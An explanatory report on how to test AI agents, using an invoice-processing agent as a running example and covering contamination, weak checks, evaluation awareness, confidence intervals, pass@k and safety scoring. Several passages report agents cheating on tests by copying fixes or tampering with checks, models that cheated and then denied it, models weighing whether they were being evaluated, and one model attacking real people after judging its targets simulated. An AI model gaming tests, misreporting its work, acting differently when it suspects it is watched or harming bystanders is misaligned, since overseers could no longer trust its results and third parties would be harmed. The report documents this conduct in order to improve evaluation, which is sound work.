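It is hard to isolate an agent completely. The Center for AI Safety hid the project history and blocked the main addresses of GitHub, the site that hosts the code, but warned that stronger models might find other routes. In Cursor's runs, one agent found a copy of the benchmark, including the hidden tests and the fix, on another website. Cursor's approach of blocking everything except a short list of sites is stricter, but it makes the test less like real work, where a programmer can search the web and read a project's history.

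The same trade-off applies to invoices. A clerk often checks how a colleague recorded a supplier's previous bills, and the agent should be able to too. If the vendor builds its tasks from last year's invoices, it should keep the entries made before each invoice arrived and remove the later ones.

### Weak checks and transcript review

Zhu, Jin and colleagues give the example of a weak test for ReLU, a function that returns zero for every negative number. If the test uses only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass. Inadequate test inputs like these raised KernelBench scores by 31 points. An agent that ignores discounts would likewise pass an invoice suite in which no supplier offers one.

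The same researchers also corrected CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, using a checklist they had developed for finding such faults. The correction reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and security experts confirmed the result. With an error that large, an agent that completes 10% of tasks could appear to complete 43%.

Stricter checks risk rejecting good work. One solution is to leave the grader's test unchanged and review the transcripts of the attempts that passed. Artificial Analysis does this with an AI judge for Terminal-Bench 4.1, the current version of the command-line benchmark. The judge reads every command and response in each passing attempt, and scores it zero if the agent tampered with the tests, copied the solution or reported a value it never calculated. Agents may install software and read documentation. An agent that searches for the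 solution but doesn't find it keeps its pass if it then does the work itself.

The judge has a lot to read and can make mistakes. Because it reviews only passes, it can only lower a score. It may also miss contamination, since an agent that remembers a fix can type it in without looking anything up.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is easier but unreliable. All five frontier models that the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

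### When the agent suspects a test

In one of Cursor's runs, the agent tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019. The testers had built the environment after the developers fixed the bug, so the installed program worked correctly. The agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it.

Recognising a test can be a problem even when the agent does all the work properly. An agent that suspects it is being tested may check a bank account more carefully than it would in use, which would make its pass a poor guide to its behaviour after release. None of the defences above solves this, and isolation could make it worse if an empty project history or a missing internet connection makes the environment look artificial.

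UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers its testing of models before release. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

The question of whether this was a test came up in 96% of the model's runs, but that doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested or acted differently as a result. The figure is also weak evidence about ordinary office tasks, since a stack of invoices may give a model less reason for suspicion than a safety test does. There is no matching figure from real use. If the question came up just as often in real jobs, its appearance wouldn't help distinguish tests from real work.

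Anthropic has a measure that is closer to behaviour. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge model scores whether the tested model's belief that it was in a test influenced a real choice. The judge found this influence in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

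How much an agent's behavior changes when it suspects a test determines how much a buyer should discount its score. Suppose an agent refuses 60% of improper payments when it suspects a test and 45% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials but only 10% of real cases, it will score about 59% in the test and 47% in use. If it refuses 60% either way, its suspicion makes no difference. The test results would barely distinguish these two possibilities, because the agent would suspect a test in all but about eight of 200 trials. The vendor could learn more by having people check a sample of the agent's real work against the same criteria.

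An agent can also behave worse when it suspects it is in a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. By that standard, if the invoice agent pays an unverified account because it thinks the money isn't real, the vendor should still count the trial as a failure, since the agent could make the same mistake with real money.

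## How much of a pass rate is chance, and how many trials are enough?

If the vendor ran the invoice agent on the same 200 tasks again, the agent would probably not pass exactly 164. A model generates its words partly at random, and a small difference early in a trial can lead to different actions later. In tests with a simulated customer, such as those of Li and colleagues, the customer's wording also changes between trials. If the vendor had written a different 200 tasks of the same four kinds, the score would also have changed.

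The 82% is therefore uncertain because the agent's results vary between trials and because the tasks are only a sample of the work. Running more trials reduces only the first kind of uncertainty.

### The variance of a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed how to separate the two sources in tests of language models, and Milletarì and Kundu applied the same reasoning to agents. Suppose each task has a true success rate ρ, the share of trials that the agent would pass if it could attempt the task forever. The testers see only N trials, so the share they observe has a variance of

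σ² = ρ(1 − ρ) / N.

This variance is largest for a task that the agent passes half the time and zero for a task that it always passes or always fails.

The pass rate p̄ is the average of the observed shares across M tasks. If the tasks stay fixed and the trials are independent, the variance of that average is E[σ²]/M, where E[σ²] is the mean of σ² across tasks. But the tasks could also have been different ones. Even with endless trials, the score would be an average of M true success rates. If those rates have a variance of τ² across all the work that the tasks represent, the average of M of them has a variance of τ²/M. By a standard result called the law of total variance, the two parts add up:

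Var(p̄) = (τ² + E[σ²]) / M.

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding trials shrinks only the one with E[σ²]. Even with endless trials, the vendor would know exactly how well the agent does on these 200 tasks but not whether another 200 would be harder or easier.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work. If they aren't, running more trials of the same tasks won't fix that. The agent should get about 75% of Office B's work right, but repeating the vendor's suite would only produce a more precise estimate of about 82%.

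### Confidence intervals for the invoice agent

With one trial per task, the two terms add up to p(1 − p)/M, where p is the true overall pass rate. A single run is therefore enough to estimate the total uncertainty, though not how much comes from each source. For the invoice agent, the variance is 0.82 × 0.18 / 200, and its square root, the standard error, is 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured 82%, from roughly 77% to 87%. If the vendor repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true pass rate.

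This method works badly with few tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that it usually makes intervals too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks, and they advise against it below a few hundred tasks. It also fails near 0% and 100%. An agent that passed 20 out of 20 would get an interval from 100% to 100%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval for rates near these extremes. For 164 passes out of 200, the Wilson interval is 76% to 87%, almost the same as before. The intervals for the separate categories are much wider:

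| Kind of task | Passed | Pass rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoices | 114 of 120 | 95% | 90% to 98% |
| Exceptions | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| Requests the agent must refuse | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Tasks with a failing tool | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |

The risk officer cares most about refusals, and the agent's success rate on these might be anywhere from 40% to nearly 80%.

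Suppose the next version passes all 20 refusal tasks. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 independent trials is (1 − f)^20, which falls to 5% when f is about 14%. At 95% confidence, the agent could still be approving about one improper request in seven. (This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% on the high side, while the intervals in the table are two-sided.) To lower the limit to 1%, the vendor would need about 300 refusal tasks with no failures.

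Re-weighting the results for a particular customer changes the interval too, because each category's variance is multiplied by the square of its share of the customer's work. The interval is about 88% to 96% for office A's pass rate of 92%, and about 68% to 82% for office B's 75%. Office B's interval is wider because more of its work falls into categories where the vendor ran only 20 or 40 tasks.

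All these figures were calculated as if the tasks were independent. Suppose the 20 refusal tasks are four fraudulent emails, each rewritten with five supplier names. If the agent always treats the five versions of an email alike, the vendor has four independent results, not 20. Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When he allowed for questions that shared a passage, the standard error tripled. The intervals also don't account for grader errors or broken tasks.

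### How much agents vary between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between identical runs. They tested three openly available models in two harnesses and at two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

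Across repeated runs in one harness, the model Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4%, averaging 23.9%. A developer that ran this agent ten times and published the best result would have gained 2.5 points over the average without improving the agent. A published improvement of two or three points between single runs could easily be due to chance.

Runs differed even at temperature 0, the setting that should in theory make a model choose the same tokens every time. The differences came from rounding and the way servers process requests together. In one task, an agent had to change how some Django code handled pages of results. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder, read more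 of the code and solved the task.

A lower temperature can also make the agent worse. One model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because the result would be for a different agent from the one customers will use.

None of the three models is among today's strongest, but current models' results also vary from trial to trial. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of Li and colleagues' 507 tasks in all 20 trials and failed 106 in all 20. On the remaining 160, nearly a third, it passed some trials and failed others.

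Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how much of the variation comes from each source. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]).

The ICC is 1 when an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, and 0 when every task has the same success rate, so that results differ only by luck. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, where agents combine facts from several documents. In many of these tests, luck accounted for a quarter to a half of the variance in single results.

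Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the ICC, the share of variance in results that comes from differences between questions, as a measure of consistency. They would trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. But the ICC can rise even when an agent's results on the same question become more variable. On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent, but their figures imply that its results on the same question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's (a variance of 0.094 compared with 0.043). GPT-4o's results varied little because it nearly always failed, and GPT-5's ICC was higher because the differences between questions had grown even more than the variation within them. An agent that passed every task 99% of the time would have an ICC of 0, even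 though its results would rarely vary.

The ICC is more useful for planning a test, because it shows how much the vendor can gain from extra trials.

### More trials or more tasks

Suppose the invoice agent's ICC is 0.6, which is within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured. The 95% interval around 82% then depends on the design of the test:

| Tasks | Trials of each | Total trials | 95% interval |
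|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±5.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±4.4 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | ±4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.4 points |

With a fixed number of trials, such as 1,000, adding new tasks improves the estimate of the average pass rate far more than repeating old ones, so it is best to spread the trials over as many tasks as possible. Repeats become worthwhile when the vendor runs out of tasks, or when writing another good one costs much more than running an old one again. Even then, most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. In an example of Miller's, where success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the estimate by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited trials of the same tasks would cut it by only two-thirds.

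Counting every trial as a new task is a common mistake that makes a pass rate look more precise than it is. Li and colleagues ran 10,140 trials of each model, 20 per task. If the trials were independent, Claude Opus 5's pass rate of 66.5% would be accurate to within about 0.9 points. The correct interval, which treats each task's trials as a group, is about four times as wide, from 62.8% to 70.2%. GPT-5.4's interval, 62.2% to 68.5%, covers most of that range. Mustahsan and colleagues' paper contains both the mistaken formula and the correct one.

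A vendor that wants to know how reliably an agent does individual tasks needs to repeat each one. When the success rate on a task is near 50%, ten trials leave it uncertain by about 30 percentage points in either direction, and 100 trials by about 10, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a robotics benchmark. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each pairing of agent and model 52 times on a single coding task. This shows in detail how results on that task vary, but not how the agent would do on others.

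Readers also need to know what an interval is meant to contain. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 engineering design tasks. With the tasks held fixed, the interval for its average normalised score was 0.305 to 0.326. That interval is narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty from choosing those 26 tasks. It also isn't a range for the next run's score, as the paper points out, because a single run varies more than an average of three. With an ICC of 0.6, the pass rates from two runs of the unchanged invoice agent on the same 200 tasks would differ by more than about five percentage points one time in 20.

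### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose the old version of the invoice agent passes 164 of the 200 tasks (82%) and a new version passes 172 of the same tasks (86%). If the two versions had attempted different tasks, the 95% interval for the four-point gain would run from −3 to +11 points, so the new version could easily be worse. Because tasks that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other, comparing the results task by task removes much of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

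Only the tasks on which the versions got different results count as evidence of a difference. Here are two ways to get the same scores:

| | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that only the new version passed | 10 | 14 |
| Tasks that only the old version passed | 2 | 6 |
| Gain | 4 points | 4 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | +0.7 to +7.3 | −0.3 to +8.3 |
| McNemar statistic | 4.08 | 2.45 |

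McNemar's test, a standard test for paired passes and failures, compares the two counts:

(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b),

where a and b are the numbers of tasks that only one version passed. A result above 3.84 would occur less than about 5% of the time if the versions were equally good. The gain therefore passes the test in the first case and fails it in the second. A reader who sees only "82%" and "86%" can't tell which case applies. The vendor should also read the transcripts of the two or six tasks that the new version broke, whatever the test shows.

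Pairing works only if both agents face the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which one group of trials used a modified copy of the code and the other used the original. The tasks had the same names, but a paired comparison was no longer valid. It would also be invalid if one version of the invoice agent had a longer time limit or a different grader.

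When testers run each task several times, they can average the trials for each task before comparing agents. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, averaged five trials per task. It then used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples of the tasks and recalculates the difference between agents each time. This separated 45 of the 55 pairs of agents with only 65 tasks, so a small suite can rank agents whose scores are far apart, but it can't reliably rank those whose scores are close.

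### Choosing the sample size

Jarmak recommends that a team start by writing down the smallest difference that would change its decision, before seeing any results. If the new version costs more to run, for example, the vendor might decide that it needs a gain of at least five points to justify the expense. The team then chooses the test's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a gain of that size if it exists. A typical choice is 80% power with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

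For two agents that attempt the same tasks once each, the number of tasks needed is roughly

M = 7.84 × (d − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and d is the share of tasks on which the agents get different results. (The 7.84 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate.) If d is 10%, detecting a gain from 82% to 87% takes about 310 tasks. Without pairing, it would take about 820 tasks for each agent. The vendor's 200 tasks can reliably detect only a gain of about six points or more. Detecting a difference between 60% and 70% without pairing takes about 356 independent trials of each system, according to *Physical AI*.

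The vendor needs an estimate of d, which it can get from a small pilot. If the estimate is too low, the full test will be too small.

A test with too little statistical power can miss real gains. The gains it does detect tend to look larger than they are, because only an unusually lucky result is big enough to reach statistical significance. If the test finds no significant difference, the vendor can't conclude that the two versions are equally good.

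Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete runs of SWE-bench Verified are needed to detect a difference between two agents. With the median variation in their study, a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, it takes two runs per agent to detect a five-point difference, nine for a two-point difference, and 36 for a one-point difference. Repeating the benchmark this many times shows which agent does better on its 500 tasks, but a two-point lead could still disappear on other tasks. Scores on a suite of 200 tasks would also vary more between runs, so more repeats would be needed.

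### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated trials can show more than an average. Testers can also use them to estimate pass@k (at least one of k trials succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). If a task's true success rate is ρ, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k and pass^k = ρ^k.

Testers don't know ρ, and putting the observed share of passes into these formulas gives biased answers. If an agent passes c out of n trials at a task, and n is at least k, the unbiased estimates are

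pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The testers then average the estimates over all tasks.

Suppose the agent passes three of five trials. The five trials form ten pairs. Both trials passed in three pairs and both failed in one, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the observed 60% would give a pass^2 of 36%, which is too high because it allows the same successful trial to count twice.

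The bias can be large. Li and colleagues used the simpler formula, which gave Kimi-K3 a pass^20 of 17.6%, but the model passed only 68 of the 507 tasks in all 20 trials, so the unbiased estimate is 13.4%. They chose the simpler formula because the unbiased one gives zero for any task with fewer than k passes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart on difficult tasks.

The overall pass rate isn't enough to calculate either measure, because both depend on how the successes are spread over the tasks. Here are two agents with the same pass rate of 75%:

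| | Pass rate | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 75% success rate | 75% | 42% | 98% |
| Half the tasks have 100%, half have 50% | 75% | 56% | 94% |

Pass^3 is 0.75³ in the first row and the average of 1³ and 0.5³ in the second. The vendor ran only one trial per task, so the invoice agent's pass^3 could be anywhere from 55% to 82%.

Real models differ in the same way. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had similar pass rates, 58.3% and 57.4%. But Astra passed 231 tasks in all 20 trials and failed 147 in all 20, while Kimi-K3 passed only 68 every time and failed only 31 every time. A company could learn which jobs to give Astra and which to keep for its staff, but almost any job given to Kimi-K3 might succeed or fail.

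Which measure is useful depends on what happens after a failure and on whether the same job comes up again.

| Product | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| A coding agent whose attempts go through reliable tests before anyone uses them | pass@k |
| A support agent that gets the same request from many customers | pass^k |
| An agent that gets one attempt at each of many different jobs | Pass rate |

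pass@k suits work where a failed attempt is harmless and easy to recognise. One of the models in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of tasks on the first attempt and 52.9% within five. To benefit from this, a company needs its own way to pick out the successful attempt, because it won't have the benchmark's answer key. For the invoice agent, pass@k would be misleading. If the first attempt pays the wrong supplier, a correct second attempt doesn't bring the money back.

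pass@k can also help developers find out what training has changed. After Milletarì and Kundu's colleagues gave a Qwen model further training on business tasks, its pass rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, but its pass@20 hardly changed. The model had mostly become better at tasks that it could already solve sometimes.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where people with the same problem expect the same answer. The model above with a first-attempt rate of 34.4% solved only 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts. This kind of consistency is only one part of reliability, and a high pass^k doesn't rule out rare but serious failures.

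pass^k applies to repeated attempts at the same task, not to a series of different ones. If an office gives either of the 75% agents three unrelated jobs chosen at random, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or 42%, for both. An office that wants to know how many of next month's invoices will need correcting should use the ordinary pass rate, weighted to match its own work.

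## What does an average pass rate leave out?

The invoice agent's 36 failures could differ greatly in seriousness. One invoice may lack only a cost centre, while the payment for another may have gone to a fraudster's bank account. The pass rate counts each as one failure. It also counts each of the 164 passes as one success, whether the agent took a minute or an hour, and even if it opened files it had no reason to read.

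### Most of the tests, few of the assignments

A score can depend heavily on what counts as a pass. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests coding agents in a simulated software company. Each of its 101 assignments starts with a brief handoff note. The agent must piece together the requirements from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues, resolve conflicting evidence, and then change the code. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

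In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), an assignment counts as solved only if all its tests pass. In the same runs, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the new tests and solved 8 assignments, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and solved 7. An agent processing invoices could also pass most checks but complete few invoices. If each invoice has five checks, and the agent passes all five on one invoice and three on each of nine others, it passes 64% of the checks and completes 10% of the invoices.

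An agent can also pass every new test and still fail the assignment if it breaks something that already worked (Antipov, 2026, *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач*).

Missing information explains only part of the gap. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received the complete requirements at the start, each passed about 16 percentage points more of the new tests, but neither completed more assignments. If an assignment consisted of five or six independent requirements, a 63% chance of meeting each would produce a completion rate of about 8%, which matches the observed rate. Raising that chance to 79% should have raised the completion rate to about 27%. Most assignments probably contain some part that these models can't do even with full instructions. But a single unfair test in each assignment would have the same effect,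 and we can't tell from the totals which explanation is correct.

The transcripts of Opus 5.5 show where some of the work got lost. The model sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up in 153 of 450 cases. Not all the failures came from poor communication, though. Among the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, Cornelißen reports, 56% failed in the implementation even though the agent knew the requirement. (A language model played the colleagues, and real ones might have been easier or harder to work with.)

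### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

Other benchmarks show similar gaps. In *ClawMark*, which simulates office work over several days, the strongest model had a weighted score of 75.8, but no model fully completed more than 20.0% of the tasks. When the payments company Stripe tested coding agents on payment integrations, the agents averaged 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check, according to *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026).

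An agent can earn a high partial score by changing nothing. *Take It From Here* (2026) tested agents that take over other people's software projects. In one condition, agents submitted 219 pieces of work, and 184 of them passed the build and regression checks but failed the test of the change itself. If the three checks counted equally, each of those 184 failures would have scored 67%.

In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents have to find and fix bugs in interactive software. The best agent fixed the bug in 59.0% of tasks and preserved the existing features in every task. These two rates average 79.5%, but an agent that changed nothing should average about 50%, because it would preserve the existing features without fixing any bugs.

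Pooling all the tests also gives more weight to jobs that have more tests. One agent in *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes across several code repositories, passed 74% of the tests for bug fixes and 40% of those for new features. The average of those two rates is 57%, but the agent's overall rate was 47% because about four-fifths of the tests were for new features. Similarly, if a grader scored every line of an invoice separately, a 40-line invoice would count as much as 40 single-line ones.

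All-or-nothing scoring can be misleading too. In one task from *ShellBench*, the benchmark of everyday tasks, an assistant must choose a restaurant and write a note naming the files that determined the budget and timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed, and 518 failed only because they didn't name all the required files. Someone who just wanted dinner would probably have accepted most of those notes, even though the request asked for the files, but an accounts department that has to justify payments to an auditor might reasonably reject them.

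Such omissions seem to be common. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that 51% of ShellBench failures involved information the agent left out, and that the agent had already collected that information in 87% of those cases.

A strict score, which counts only fully completed assignments, also can't separate agents when nearly all of them fail. In SWE-CoWork, nine of the eleven models completed at most one assignment. Their shares of tests passed still differed, and Seed Evolving had the highest of the nine at 39.1%.

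*sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can do the work of senior engineers, counts an attempt as a pass if it meets every criterion marked "crux" or "critical", even if it misses others. The benchmark also calculates a score for partial progress, weighted by severity, but leaves it off the leaderboard. The invoice agent's vendor could likewise treat the supplier, amount and bank account as critical, but not the wording of the memo line.

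*SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app development, uses the same runs to report both the share of tasks in which every test passes and the share of all tests passed. Reporting both is usually best because a buyer needs the full-completion rate to know how many jobs will still need a person, while a developer can use the partial score to see whether the agent is getting closer to completing tasks. Neither figure shows how long the remaining work will take, because someone must first find out what is missing. Opus 5.5's handoff notes listed 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed their tests.

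### Safety failures in correct work

ShellBench grades safety alongside correctness. Its 100 tasks follow patterns in more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants, and most start with a large collection of files, including outdated records. A judge model grades 90 of the tasks against 721 yes-or-no criteria, 340 for correctness and 381 for safety. The first edition, in November 2026, covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts, and the December edition covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average pass rate in the December edition, at 62.5%.

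In the December results, 17.1% of attempts failed at least one safety criterion. Among the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion. If ShellBench had graded only correctness, the average pass rate would have been 48.3% instead of 42.9%.

In ShellBench, a safety failure means that the agent took a harmful or prohibited step, or left out a precaution that the criterion required. In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts failed the safety criterion by recommending a duplicate payment or an incorrect invoice total. In another task, 76% failed because their plan didn't cover a child's school pickup. An agent could fail that criterion simply by not mentioning the pickup. The safety rate therefore combines dangerous recommendations with omissions, without weighting them by the harm they might cause.

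The judge's safety verdicts are also uncertain, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 17.1%. When people rechecked a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, they confirmed only 10 of its 17 safety failures and overturned 3 of its 84 safety passes. The unconfirmed failures suggest that 17.1% is too high. But passes are much more common than failures, and each task has several safety criteria, so even a small share of false passes could hide many unsafe attempts.

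Two models with nearly the same pass rate can differ in safety. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 58.8% of attempts and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 58.7%. Among attempts where the work was fully correct, GPT-6.2 Astra failed a safety criterion in 4.2% and Gemini 4 Carbon in 13.8%.

The harness made little difference to safety on average. Across the 18 models tested in every harness, the average share of attempts with a safety failure ranged from 16.1% in Codex to 18.1% in Claude Code. Some models varied more between harnesses. Meta's Muse Wonder Full failed a safety criterion in 10.3% of attempts in Codex and 26.0% in Claude Code, and its pass rate fell from 49.4% in Codex to 38.1% in Claude Code.

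Most of those extra safety failures probably came from attempts that produced no work. Muse Wonder Full failed every criterion in 18.9% of its Claude Code attempts, which *ShellBench* treats as a sign that the agent delivered nothing. Without those attempts, its safety failure rate in Claude Code falls from 26.0% to about 9%. The more likely problem is the connection between the model and the harness, but a company that saw only the 26.0% might look for unsafe behavior in the model instead.

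### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures to report alongside the pass rate, grouped into four dimensions. The Princeton University researchers took the underlying ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated trials of a task have the same result, follow similar steps and use similar resources |
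| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

For consistency of results, testers run each task several times and calculate the share of trials passed, p̂. Then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)².

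A task contributes 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes half the time. Suppose two agents attempt the same four tasks five times each:

| | Trials passed on each task | Pass rate | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5, 5, 3, 0 | 65% | 0.76 |
| Agent B | 4, 3, 3, 3 | 65% | 0.12 |

An office can plan around agent A's failures but not agent B's, like those of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 in Li and colleagues' test. But an agent that failed every trial would score a perfect 1 for consistency, so the score means little without the pass rate. The score also tends to be too high when there are few trials. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task would average 0.2 over five trials instead of 0.

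Fault robustness compares results on the same tasks with and without injected faults, such as timeouts:

fault robustness = pass rate with faults / pass rate without faults, up to a maximum of 1.

If the invoice agent passed 95% of routine invoices when its tools worked and 76% when some tool calls failed, its fault robustness would be 0.80 (76/95). An agent whose rate fell from 40% to 36% would score 0.90 and look more robust, although it would complete fewer than half as many invoices when tool calls failed. The vendor also can't calculate this ratio from its existing results, because its 20 tasks with a failing tool aren't the same tasks as its 120 routine invoices.

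For predictability, the testers ask the agent after each task how confident it is of success. If c is that confidence, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)².

(The usual Brier score is just the average. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.) Here are three ways in which the invoice agent might state its confidence on the 200 tasks it attempted:

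| Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% on every task | 0.82 |
| 82% on every task | 0.85 |
| 95% on the 164 passes, 30% on the 36 failures | 0.98 |

In the second row, the agent is well calibrated because its stated confidence matches its success rate, but this doesn't help a clerk decide which invoices to check. In the last row, the clerk could find every error by checking the low-confidence invoices. Rabanser and colleagues measure both calibration and this ability to separate successes from failures, called discrimination. The Brier score also depends on how often the agent succeeds. An agent that passed 99% of its tasks and always reported full confidence would score 0.99 without warning the clerk about any of its errors.

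The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues also calculate a safety score, but they keep it out of the average. They multiply the share of trials with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. If an agent behaved perfectly in 99% of trials and caused the most serious kind of harm in the other 1%, its safety score would still be 0.99. If that score were averaged equally with the other three, the harmful trials would lower the overall score by only a quarter of a point out of 100. The researchers recommend treating safety as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset.

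Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors, running each task five times. Accuracy improved substantially over that period, but reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The average hides differences between the measures. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but outcome consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In repeated trials, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still affected many models' results.

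Most models scored close to the maximum for fault robustness, but that score applies only to the kinds of fault that the testers injected. Agents had trouble with a different kind in AGIBenchmark, when a posting returned an ambiguous status. An agent can respond to a clear timeout by trying again, whereas an ambiguous status requires it to check what happened first.

These results show that a rising pass rate is weak evidence that an agent has become more consistent or better at recognising its own errors. They don't measure how reliable today's agents are, because none of the models is from the current generation and each benchmark was run with only one harness.

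### Actions that change records

Rabanser and colleagues found that the most common safety violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Cuadron and colleagues, who also identified τ-bench's faulty tasks, examined how much such actions matter compared with steps that only gather information.

For each trial, they separately counted the actions that changed records, such as refunds and cancellations, and all other actions, such as looking up an order. They compared both counts with those from a successful trial of the same task. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each extra or missing action changed the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio further below 1 means a larger drop in the odds.

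| Model | Workflow | Odds ratio per record-changing action | Odds ratio per other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Suppose GPT-5 has an 80% chance of completing an airline task, or odds of 4 to 1. One extra or missing record change multiplies the odds by 0.13, which lowers the chance to 34%. One extra or missing lookup lowers it only from 80% to 79%.

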